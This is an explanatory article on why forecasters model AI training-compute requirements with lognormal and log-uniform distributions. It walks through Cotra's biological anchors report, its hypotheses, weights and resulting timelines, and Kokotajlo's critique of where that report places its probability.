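# Lognormal distributions over training compute in forecasts of transformative AI

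## Why uncertainty about training compute is put on a logarithmic scale

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into producing an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a rate: operations per second.) AI models learn by trial and error over enormous numbers of examples, and every example costs arithmetic, so the totals are very large. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a 1 followed by 23 zeros, according to the retrospective essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

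Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters use training compute to estimate when it might arrive. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020, and in which year a developer could afford that much.

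Her probability distribution over training compute combines several rival hypotheses, whose central estimates range from about 10^27 to about 10^41 FLOP, a span of fourteen orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so +12 OOM means a trillion times more.

An ordinary scale handles a range of many orders of magnitude badly. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the training compute required lies between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, and spreads probability evenly over that interval. About 90% of the probability then falls between 10^40 and 10^41, and only one part in a million falls below 10^35. The forecaster meant to express ignorance, but this distribution implies that the requirement is almost certainly near the top of the range. If the forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the exponent instead, each of the 17 orders of magnitude gets about 6%, and the median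 drops from 5 × 10^40 to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

Powers of ten also suit the history of training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, wrote in its 2022 summary of the report that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. On a chart with a linear scale, nearly all of that history would look like a flat line near zero.

### The lognormal and the log-uniform

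A positive quantity X has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar symmetrical bell curve:

log10 X ~ Normal(m, s²)

The median of X is 10^m, and s is the standard deviation of log10 X, measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). About 68% of the probability lies within s OOM of the median, and about 95% lies within 2s. With the illustrative values m = 33 and s = 3, X has about a 68% chance of lying between 10^30 and 10^36 and about a 95% chance of lying between 10^27 and 10^39.

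A log-uniform distribution has no probability outside its bounds, a and b, and gives every order of magnitude between them the same probability. Its density at x is 1/(x ln(b/a)), and the probability of a value between c and d is log(d/c)/log(b/a), which depends only on ratios. The median is the geometric mean of the bounds, √(ab). For a range from 1 to 1,000 seconds, which Cotra used for one of her inputs, the median is about 32 seconds. A uniform distribution over the same range would have a median of about 500 seconds.

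The choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution matters little for a quantity that people know well. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a practical guide for experimental scientists, notes that the two are nearly indistinguishable when the lognormal's geometric standard deviation (10^s in the notation here) is below about 1.3, which corresponds to s of about 0.11 OOM. At s = 3, the geometric standard deviation is 1,000.

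### Uncertain factors that multiply

In *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences*, Limpert, Stahel and Abbt (2001) explained that various forces acting independently lead to a normal distribution when their effects add and a lognormal one when their effects multiply.

The reason is that logarithms turn products into sums. If X = X1 × X2 × … × Xn, then log X = log X1 + log X2 + … + log Xn. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities with finite variance approaches a normal distribution, provided that no single one of them dominates the sum. So log X approaches a normal distribution, and X approaches a lognormal. If the factors are themselves lognormal the result is exact for any number of them, even two, with

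m = m1 + … + mn and s² = s1² + … + sn²

An estimate of training compute is a product of several quantities. In Cotra's main hypotheses, these are the computation the model performs per unit of experience, the amount of experience it needs for one useful learning signal, and the number of such signals it needs.

The rule for adding variances also explains why Fermi estimates, rough calculations that multiply several guesses together, are often more accurate than the errors in their factors suggest. Suppose each of five factors is typically off by a factor of 2, or 0.30 OOM, in either direction. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the product is √5 × 0.30 = 0.67 OOM, a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. If all five errors are in the same direction, none of them cancel and the product is off by a factor of 2^5 = 32.

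One poorly estimated factor is enough to make the whole estimate unreliable. If one of the five factors is off by a factor of 1,000 and the other four are still off by a factor of 2, the typical error becomes √(3² + 4 × 0.30²) = 3.06 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1,150. Better estimates of the other four would barely change it.

Forecasters have to defend the assumption that errors in their inputs are independent, and for training compute it fails in at least one important case. Cotra pointed out that a model that does more computation per second will usually also have more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and therefore need more data. An error in the estimate of computation per second therefore affects the product twice. She estimated that a 1 OOM shift in this input would shift training compute by about 2 OOM. She assumed that data needs grow as the parameter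 count to the power of roughly 0.8, which makes the combined exponent 1.8. If the two errors had been independent, with sizes of 1 and 0.8 OOM, the typical combined error would have been only 1.3 OOM.

Other fields have had similar trouble justifying the lognormal. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* criticises risk assessors who adopted it for differences in human susceptibility. Some of them had appealed to the central limit theorem without identifying the factors or explaining why they should multiply, and other distributions could fit the data as well or better. Cotra's calculation is better justified on this point, since she named her factors and they do multiply. But she has only three, and the theorem describes what happens as the number of factors grows.

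### Equal probability for every order of magnitude

The log-uniform has a separate justification that does not depend on factors. It comes from an old question in statistics about what probabilities to assign to a positive quantity before knowing even its rough size. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, took up a rule that he credited to Laplace. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), the rule assigns a uniform distribution to a parameter that can take any real value, and to the logarithm of a parameter that must be positive.

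The argument rests on scale invariance, and *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* sets it out in a few lines. Someone who has no idea of the scale of θ should be indifferent to multiplying it by a constant β. This requires

p(θ) dθ = p(βθ) β dθ, and so p(βθ) = p(θ)/β

The solution is p(θ) ∝ 1/θ. The probability that θ lies between a and b is then proportional to ln(b/a), so the range from 10^24 to 10^25 is as probable as the range from 10^40 to 10^41.

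Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, derived results of this kind from the broader principle that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same probabilities. If one forecaster counts in FLOP and another in trillions of FLOP, and neither knows anything about the scale, they face the same problem and should write down the same function. The only function that lets them do so without contradicting each other is 1/θ.

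The area under 1/θ between zero and infinity is infinite, so the function is not a proper probability distribution. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) describes Jeffreys's answer as the most widely accepted one, but says many view it with suspicion because it conflicts with the standard axioms of probability. The usual remedy is to cut the range off at both ends, which yields the log-uniform distribution. The forecaster has to choose those ends, because the argument from ignorance doesn't determine where they should be. The choice affects the forecast: a log-uniform from 10^24 to 10^41 has its median at 10^32.5, and raising the upper end to 10^58 moves the median to 10^41.

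*Jeffreys priors versus experienced physicist priors* accepts a log-uniform distribution, one that is flat in the logarithm, for a positive quantity of unknown order of magnitude. It rejects that distribution as a default for the error of a routine measurement, because experimenters usually have a fair idea of the error's size. Cotra's choices fit this advice reasonably well. She used log-uniform ranges for her biggest source of uncertainty, the amount of experience behind one learning signal, which she thought could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. For inputs where she had a central estimate, she used distributions with a peak.

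### An earlier use: the Fermi paradox

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applied wide logarithmic distributions to a question in astronomy two years before Cotra's report. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the universe holds many civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. The expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, by multiplying seven factors. Most authors had used a single best guess for each factor.

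A toy example in the paper shows the problem with best guesses. Nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2, are multiplied to give the chance of intelligent life arising at a given star. Using 0.1 for each makes that chance one in a billion, and the probability that a galaxy of 100 billion stars has no intelligent life is then about 4 × 10^-44. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

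"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives six of the seven factors in the Drake equation log-uniform distributions. It bases the seventh, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, on a lognormal rate with a standard deviation of 50 OOM. The resulting distribution for N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, has a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% probability that N is below 1.

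### Why forecasters report medians

A gap of that size between mean and median is normal for wide distributions of this kind. The average of e^Y, for a normal variable Y with mean μ and variance σ², is e^(μ + σ²/2). Converting to base 10 gives, for a lognormal,

mean/median = 10^(1.15 s²)

The square in the exponent makes the gap grow very quickly:

| s (OOM) | Typical error, as a factor | Mean divided by median | Chance that X exceeds its mean |
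|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 12% |
| 2 | 100 | 40,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^10 | 0.03% |

At s = 3, the mean is about 10 OOM above the median. Half of its value comes from outcomes more than 20 OOM above the median, which together have a probability of less than three in a trillion. No forecaster has an informed opinion about outcomes that remote, so the mean mostly reflects the formula chosen for the far tail. *The mathematics of market timing* describes the same effect in investment returns, which also multiply, so that rare sequences of results raise the average well above the typical result. A log-uniform distribution has the same problem. Between 10^24 and 10^41, its mean is about 3 × 10^39, some 7 OOM above its median.

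Medians and other percentiles do not have this problem. They also fit the purpose, because a forecast of when developers could afford the necessary compute depends on the probability that the requirement falls below a given budget, not on the average requirement.

### Humps, tails and the centre

Sandberg and colleagues multiplied seven factors to get N. On a logarithmic scale, its distribution looked close to a mixture of two bell curves, with a head and a separate long tail, so it was not lognormal. They explained that seven factors are too few to smooth out one factor that itself has two peaks.

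Combining rival hypotheses can produce several humps more directly. A forecaster who is unsure which hypothesis is right takes a weighted sum of their distributions, and the central limit theorem for products does not apply to that step. Suppose one hypothesis puts the requirement near 10^28 FLOP and another near 10^41, each with s = 2, and the forecaster weights them equally. The median of the mixture is about 10^34.5 FLOP, but the probability that the requirement lies within 1 OOM of the median is only 0.3%.

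With s = 3, a lognormal's upper tail gives about one chance in 30,000 to a requirement more than 12 OOM above the median. A forecaster who thinks there is a 1% chance of an unforeseen obstacle that large has to add that probability separately, as Cotra did when she reserved 10% for the possibility that all of her biological hypotheses were too low.

Using a logarithmic scale does not determine where the distribution should be centred. If a forecaster sets each of five factors 1 OOM too high, the product is 5 OOM too high, however carefully they worked out the spread. Critics of the 2020 report later argued that its biological starting points have no bearing on AI, an objection that no choice of shape would answer. Sandberg and colleagues admitted that the right centre for their lognormal was "highly unclear". This was acceptable for their purposes because they chose a centre that made their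 own argument harder, and raising it by another 10 OOM had only a minor effect on the result. A forecast of when TAI will arrive has no such conservative choice, because a centre that is too high makes TAI look further off than it is, and one that is too low makes it look closer.

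## How the 2020 report built its distribution

Cotra took the centres of her distributions from biology. She set up six hypotheses, each based on a biological anchor such as the size of the human genome or the computation a brain does over a lifetime. For each hypothesis, she estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model if that anchor were the right guide. She then removed the amounts of compute that companies could already afford, weighted the hypotheses and added up the results. She accounted for improvements in algorithms after 2020 separately, when she converted compute into dates.

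### The training formula

Three of the six hypotheses, which she called the neural network hypotheses, carry 65% of the weight. They share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs before it gets one useful learning signal.
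- P is the number of parameters in the model.
- K × P^α is the number of learning signals that a model of that size needs. K and α are constants that researchers estimate from existing models.

A worked example in the report shows the formula in use. In 2020 no model could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, and Cotra asked what training one would cost. She assumed a model larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with F = 10^11 and P = 3 × 10^9. People need hours to get good at a new game, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^10 learning signals, and the total comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar that is $200 million, which made it unsurprising to her that nobody had done it. (Her written equation has 10^11 where P should be, but her answer is the correct one for P = 3 × 10^9.)

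### Computation and parameters

Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10^15 FLOP/s. She centred F one order of magnitude higher, at 10^16, to account for how 2020 architectures compared with brains. She thought this adjustment could be wrong by about three orders of magnitude in either direction. Later critics objected to this step more than to any of the later arithmetic.

She derived the parameter count, P, from F, the FLOP per second needed to run the model. In typical neural networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass, which is one processing of an input. She expected a transformative model to need 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second. For comparison, synapses in the brain fire about 0.1 to 2 times per second, people read about four words per second, and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1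 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10^16 would have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters.

Cotra leaned towards the high end of the ratio of F to P because researchers would prefer models with fewer parameters, which need less data. "For simplicity", she gave P the same distribution as F, shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude. That centres P on about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

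### How much data a model of that size needs

The exponent α determines how fast data needs grow with model size. A model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the data if α is 1, and about six times as much at Cotra's central value of 0.8. She treated α as uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and allowed roughly 1.5 orders of magnitude of further uncertainty in the amount of data needed at a given size.

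An error in α has little effect on the data requirement for models near the sizes already trained, since the constants have to fit those models. The effect grows with the distance of the extrapolation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and 3 × 10^14 parameters is a little over 3 OOM more, so an error of 0.2 in α changes the data requirement by about 0.65 OOM.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, later tested parts of this formula on models that learn by acting and receiving rewards. They measured how the best model size, P, grows with the compute budget. If P grows as compute to the power b, and compute is proportional to P times the amount of data, then data grows as P to the power 1/b − 1, which corresponds to Cotra's α. Their values of b ran from about 0.40 to 0.65 in a set of simple video games and came to about 0.76 in the strategy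 game Dota 2. These give α between roughly 0.3 and 1.5, which includes 0.8 but doesn't strongly support it. They suspected that careful enough measurement might give b = 0.5, and so α = 1, in every domain, but called their own results inconclusive. They also warned that the extrapolation in the biological anchors framework is especially sensitive to this exponent.

### The horizon length

Cotra was less sure of H than of any other input. Her argument for long horizons starts from how inefficiently models learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, went through 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players train for a few years. She thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubted that researchers could write a learning procedure that good by hand. They would more likely have to train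 a model to be good at learning (meta-learning). Natural selection produced that ability in animals over many generations, each lasting months or years, so a single useful signal about whether one model learns better than another might also take months or years.

She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. Human overseers can reward behaviour they expect to have good results later, without waiting for those results. Researchers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. A model also may not need to be good at everything. A game of Dota 2 lasts about twenty minutes, but OpenAI's program played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

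A real task mixes skills with different horizons, so its average, or effective, horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of the report's toy models, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of what is left goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Changing q can therefore move the training requirement by more than five orders of magnitude, and nobody had a way to measure q for a task that no model could yet do.

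She responded by dividing the range, "somewhat arbitrarily", into three classes of 3 OOM each and making each a separate hypothesis:

- short horizon, from 1 second to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), with a median of 32 seconds
- medium horizon, from 17 minutes to 10^6 seconds (12 days), with a median of 8.8 hours
- long horizon, from 12 days to 10^9 seconds (32 years), with a median of about one year

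Within each class H is log-uniform. (Her text puts the bottom of the long class at 8.8 hours, but that would contradict both its width and its median.)

The formula makes compute proportional to the horizon length H. Hilton and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which a model labels handwritten digits. The reward came immediately, but they varied the window over which the training algorithm spread credit for it, from 1 step to 256. The number of examples needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the window. Proportionality is therefore a good approximation at long horizons, but at short ones doubling H less than doubles the data. The window had little effect on the exponent that relates model size to compute, which supports treating H as a separate multiplier. Cotra's H also covers rare or noisy rewards, which the digit task did not test.

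The resulting medians are about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for medium and 10^38 for long. The median horizon lengths are three orders of magnitude apart, so the unrounded figures are probably nearer 3 × 10^31 for short and 3 × 10^37 for long. Epoch AI rounded these to 10^32 and 10^37 in its summary.

The formula's central values, including K = 1,700 and H = 32 seconds, give 2 × 10^32 FLOP, roughly ten times the short-horizon median. Some gap is expected because Cotra combined whole distributions, not just their central values. But the same calculation for her genome hypothesis also gives a result about ten times too high, so the K in her worked example is probably larger than the K she used for her charts.

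### Why the factors are not independent

Because P is F shifted down by 1.5 OOM, log P = log F − 1.5, and the formula becomes

log C = (1 + α) log F + log H + log K − 1.5α

where C is training compute and the logarithms are to base 10. At α = 0.8, the factor 1 + α is the combined exponent of 1.8 for errors in F.

The link also widens the distribution. For a fixed α, the variance of log C is

s² = (1 + α)² s_F² + s_H² + s_K²

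Suppose F has a standard deviation of 2 OOM and K has a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. A log-uniform distribution over 3 OOM has a standard deviation of 3/√12, or 0.87 OOM. The total then has a standard deviation of 4.0 OOM, and F accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. If P kept the same spread but varied independently of F, the total's standard deviation would be 3.1 OOM.

H contributes little to this sum, even though she was least sure of it, because its range is divided among three hypotheses. Over the full nine orders of magnitude, H would have a standard deviation of 2.6 OOM, but most of that spread is now between the hypotheses, so it enters the forecast through the weights she gave them.

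### The genome hypothesis

The genome hypothesis keeps F at 10^16 and uses the same scaling law, but centres P on 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Cotra allowed about 3 OOM of uncertainty on either side of the central value of P and made H log-uniform between 1 and 32 years. The median is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. This is lower than the median for medium horizons, despite the much longer horizon, because the model has far fewer parameters to train.

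She doubted that researchers could soon design such a model, because each parameter would have to account for millions of FLOP per second, far more than in ordinary networks. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as a hint about how much of a network's training has to involve long horizons. But the video-game example counted against this too. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so if the genome set the cost of learning to learn, a model that could master new games would have cost less than $3 million instead of $200 million, yet researchers had tried to produce one and failed.

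### The lifetime and evolution hypotheses

The remaining two hypotheses skip the formula and start from a total amount of computation.

The lifetime hypothesis starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a skewed lognormal with a median of 3 orders of magnitude (OOM), a standard deviation of about 5 OOM and a longer tail to the right, which puts the median requirement at 10^27 FLOP. She chose the 3 OOM "somewhat arbitrarily", but gave reasons for a large upward shift. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and babies may start with knowledge that evolution built in. She also cited a comparison of human technology with nature, in which human products were 1 to 3 OOM worse on the energy needed to run them and 3 to 5 OOM worse on the energy needed to make them, which is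 the closer analogy to training a model.

For the evolution hypothesis, she added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, a period she took to be about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one was comparable to a nematode, doing about 10^4 FLOP/s. This gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. She then multiplied by a skewed lognormal with a median of 0 OOM, again a standard deviation of about 5 OOM, and a longer left tail, since researchers might well do better than natural selection.

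A skewed lognormal has this density for y = log10 X:

f(y) = (2/ω) φ((y − ξ)/ω) Φ(λ(y − ξ)/ω)

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and ξ and ω set the location and width. When λ = 0, the last factor is constant and the curve is a normal distribution. A positive λ suppresses the left side and leaves a longer tail on the right, and a negative λ does the reverse. Cotra could therefore put the median at a given multiple of the anchor and still spread the probability unevenly around it. Under the lifetime hypothesis, for example, a model might need far more compute if it learns less efficiently than a child, but it is less likely to need far less.

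She admitted that the centre of the evolution distribution was a compromise. She believed researchers could improve on evolution in fairly obvious ways, such as using smaller populations, which argued for a lower median. She left it at 10^41 partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation, and called this "an easy fudge". In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) complained that bounds on inputs like these are hard to set and "sometimes arbitrary". They instead converted the solar energy that reached the Earth into FLOP at the efficiency of a human body, which gave an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40, less than 1 OOM below hers. The agreement is reassuring about the size of the total, but not about its relevance to training an AI model.

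### Removing amounts that companies could already afford

Some of these distributions assigned non-negligible probability to amounts of training compute that companies had already used. AlphaStar's training run took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra argued that if a somewhat larger run could produce a transformative model, some company would have paid for it, or would at least have built models with a massive economic effect along the way.

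To reflect this, she multiplied each density by a factor that is 0 below 10^23 FLOP, 1 above 10^27, and rises linearly with the exponent in between, so that it is one half at 10^25. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime distribution, 10% from the short-horizon one, and less than 5% from each of the others. She then rescaled each distribution to total 1. The lifetime median rose from 10^27 to 10^28.

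Rescaling leaves out part of the evidence, because a hypothesis that gave 30% of its probability to the wrong outcomes should also lose credibility as a whole. Under Bayes' rule, its weight is multiplied by the share of its probability that survives, here 0.7, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Cotra made this correction by judgement and described it as "almost a factor of ~2" against the lifetime hypothesis, somewhat larger than the factor of 1.4 that a 30% loss implies.

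### The weights and the mixture

She set the weights by starting with the hypothesis that required the most compute and working down. She thought there was about a 90% chance that the compute in the evolution hypothesis, or less, would be enough, because models already matched animals at tasks such as recognising objects with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution had used. She also considered 75% defensible, but not 50% or less. She then put the chance that the long-horizon compute or less would be enough at 80%, which left 10% for evolution. Of that 80%, she gave 35 percentage points in total to the three hypotheses that required the least compute, 30 to medium horizons, which she considered the most likely, and the remaining 15 to long horizons.

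| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^27 (10^28 after the update) | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, H up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
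| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra said the weights depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". Epoch AI's summary lists 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, but her text gives short horizons more weight than long ones.

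The combined distribution is the weighted sum

p(x) = w1 p1(x) + w2 p2(x) + … + w7 p7(x)

A mixture like this would not be lognormal even if its components were, and they are not. The neural network hypotheses contain a log-uniform factor, the lifetime and evolution hypotheses contain skewed factors, and the update against low compute requirements cut into the lower tails. Much of the final width comes from differences between the hypotheses. If each of the six put all its probability at its median, the mixture would still have a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOM. An earlier version centred the lifetime hypothesis near 10^24 FLOP, and its combined curve had two clear humps. Moving that hypothesis up by 3 OOM left only a modest bump.

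The seventh piece covers the possibility that all six hypotheses are too low. Cotra could not say how much compute would then be enough, so she drew an arbitrary "dummy distribution" to fill out the chart. In the timing calculation, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in this case. The combined distribution therefore has a median but no mean or 95th percentile.

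## How the shape of the distribution changes the forecast date

To turn her distribution into dates, Cotra estimated how much compute a developer could afford for one training run in each year up to 2100. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of the distribution at or below that amount, after an allowance for better algorithms. If C is the 2020 compute requirement, then

P(TAI by year Y) = P(C ≤ A × D × E)

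- A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2020 and year Y.
- D is the most that any developer would spend on one training run that year, in dollars.
- E is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys that year.

The product A × D × E is the effective compute available in year Y. C has a wide distribution, but Cotra projected each of the other factors along a single path.

In Epoch AI's summary of the three trends, better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2 to 3 years, up to a cap that depends on the hypothesis. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about 6 orders of magnitude. Spending starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025, then doubles every 2 years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

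Effective compute can be roughly projected from 2020 prices, when a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. If a dollar buys four times as many FLOP by 2025, algorithms are four times as efficient and $1 billion is available to spend, effective compute is about 10^27.2 FLOP. After that, falling compute prices add 0.12 OOM a year, higher spending 0.15 and better algorithms about 0.12, for a total of 0.39. By 2030 effective compute is about 10^29.2 FLOP, roughly 6 OOM above the 10^23 FLOP of the largest training runs of 2020. Growth slows to about 0.25 OOM a year when spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s.

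In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher researching AI timelines, used a ruler to measure the median of Cotra's distribution on her chart and got about 10^35 FLOP. The rough trends above reach that level in about 2047. Cotra's own curves for prices and algorithms flatten over time, so they reach it later.

### The forecast and its variants

The full model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the model's probability by 2100 as "almost 80%". Epoch AI lists about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

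In Cotra's forecast, the probability of transformative AI rises by 40 percentage points between 2031 and 2052, but by less than 30 between 2052 and 2100. The rise slows partly because affordable compute grows more slowly, and partly because she set aside 10% for the possibility that training requires more compute than any of her six hypotheses implies, which keeps the total below 90%.

The model estimates when the compute to train TAI will be affordable, which may not be when TAI arrives. Cotra thought the model overstates the chance of TAI in the near future, because regulation or some other bottleneck could cause delays, and understates it later on, because researchers will probably have found other routes to TAI by then.

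She also worked out a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 critique of an article by Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, sets them beside her best guess:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The aggressive probability for 2036 is more than twenty times the conservative one, but for 2100 it is only one and a half times as high. Cotra considered these versions defensible, and a commenter on the critique warned against reading them as a formal confidence interval. She also described her estimates as "very much in flux" when she released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, and Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave the 2036 probability as roughly 15%.

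The critique also incidentally tests how the distribution's shape affects the forecast. It fitted a lognormal and a log-uniform distribution to the arrival date itself, making each match her probabilities of 18% by 2036 and 80% by 2100. The two curves give almost the same probability of arrival by 2060, 40% and 41%, whereas her own model reaches 50% by 2052. Her probability rises quickly while spending is growing and slowly afterwards, which neither standard shape reproduces, so fitting one to only two of her probabilities does not recover her median.

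### A toy example

To isolate the effect of width, consider a simpler case in which the median requirement is 10^35 FLOP, developers can afford 10^29 FLOP today, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. These numbers are illustrative but not far from Cotra's for 2030.

Today's training compute budget is 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) below the median requirement. If the requirement is lognormal with a standard deviation of 3 OOM, the budget is two standard deviations below the median, and the chance that it is already enough is 2.3%. If the standard deviation is 5 OOM, the budget is 1.2 standard deviations below the median, and the chance is 11.5%.

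Dividing by the growth rate of effective compute converts orders of magnitude (OOM) into years, so the arrival date has a standard deviation of 6 years in the narrow case and 10 years in the wide one. The median date is 12 years away in both cases, because effective compute takes that long to grow by 6 OOM.

The same test works for other shapes. Every distribution in this table has a median of 10^35 FLOP:

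| Shape | s (OOM) | Enough today | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 3 | 2.3% | 12% | 37% | 91% |
| Log-uniform | 3 | 0% | 16% | 40% | 89% |
| Lognormal | 5 | 11.5% | 24% | 42% | 79% |
| Log-uniform | 5 | 15% | 30% | 44% | 73% |
| Skewed, longer lower tail | 5 | 15% | 26% | 42% | 84% |
| Skewed, longer upper tail | 5 | 5% | 20% | 42% | 76% |

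(The skewed rows use the density given earlier for a skewed lognormal, with λ = −4 and λ = 4.)

The six probabilities range from zero to 15% for today but differ by at most 7 percentage points ten years out. Reversing the skew while keeping the median and standard deviation the same changes today's probability by a factor of three. The narrow log-uniform gives exactly zero because its lower bound, 10^29.8 FLOP, is just above today's budget. A forecaster who picks that bound casually rules out TAI for the next year and a half without evidence.

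If the forecaster reserves some probability for "never", a wider distribution makes the median date slightly later. Reserving 10% moves the overall median from the 50% point of the lognormal to its 55.6% point, which is 0.8 years later with s = 3 and 1.4 years later with s = 5.

The lower part of Cotra's distribution resembles a fairly wide lognormal. A lognormal with a median of 10^35 FLOP must have a standard deviation (s) of about 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) to put 8% of its probability at or below 10^29.2 FLOP, the training compute that the rough trends reach in 2030.

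### Kokotajlo's argument about twelve orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo accepted Cotra's framework but disputed where she placed the probability. Her median of 10^35 FLOP is 12 orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2020, so she in effect gave even odds that a trillion times more compute would be enough for TAI with the ideas of that year. He asked readers to imagine that a "Compute Fairy" had made every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and to estimate how likely it is that TAI would have appeared by the end of 2020.

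He sketched five projects that researchers could then have attempted. One was a game-playing system the size of a human brain, trained on the 30,000 games in an online store as well as on text and video. Another was a language model with 10^17 parameters, whose copies would be organised into large bureaucracies to divide up tasks. The other three were a simulation of evolution, automated engineering design, and a search over simulated brains that starts from a rough scan. He thought any of the five would probably be transformative and put the chance of TAI at 90%, or 99% before allowing for other people's disagreement.

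Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that if the brain simulation had a good chance of working, someone should already have done the same for a worm. A nematode has 302 neurons, and the equivalent search would cost about $3. Kokotajlo conceded that this project was the least likely of the five to succeed, though he still gave it better than even odds. He later said that, more generally, the argument could fail if models stopped improving smoothly with scale, and he put the chance of that happening within the next 6 orders of magnitude at about 20%.

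To calculate the effect on the forecast date, he raised the probability below 10^35 FLOP in Cotra's distribution from 50% to 80%, a more cautious figure than his own. He kept the shape of that part the same, so every probability in it is multiplied by 1.6. Cotra's model reached 30% a little after 2040. That 30% becomes 48%, so the median moves from the early 2050s to a little after 2040, about ten years earlier.

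In the toy example with s = 4, the same change lowers the median by about 2 OOM, which makes the forecast date four years earlier at 0.5 OOM a year. The shift is ten years in Cotra's model because her affordable compute grows much more slowly by the 2040s.

Kokotajlo considered this estimate conservative because the scaled distribution drops implausibly sharply at 10^35, an arbitrary round number. The density is 1.6 times its original value just below that point and 0.4 times just above it, a fourfold drop. Someone who puts 80% probability below 10^35 should have a density that is already declining before it. In the discussion that followed, he suggested that 80% by +12 OOM should go with at least 50% by +9 and perhaps 25% by +6.

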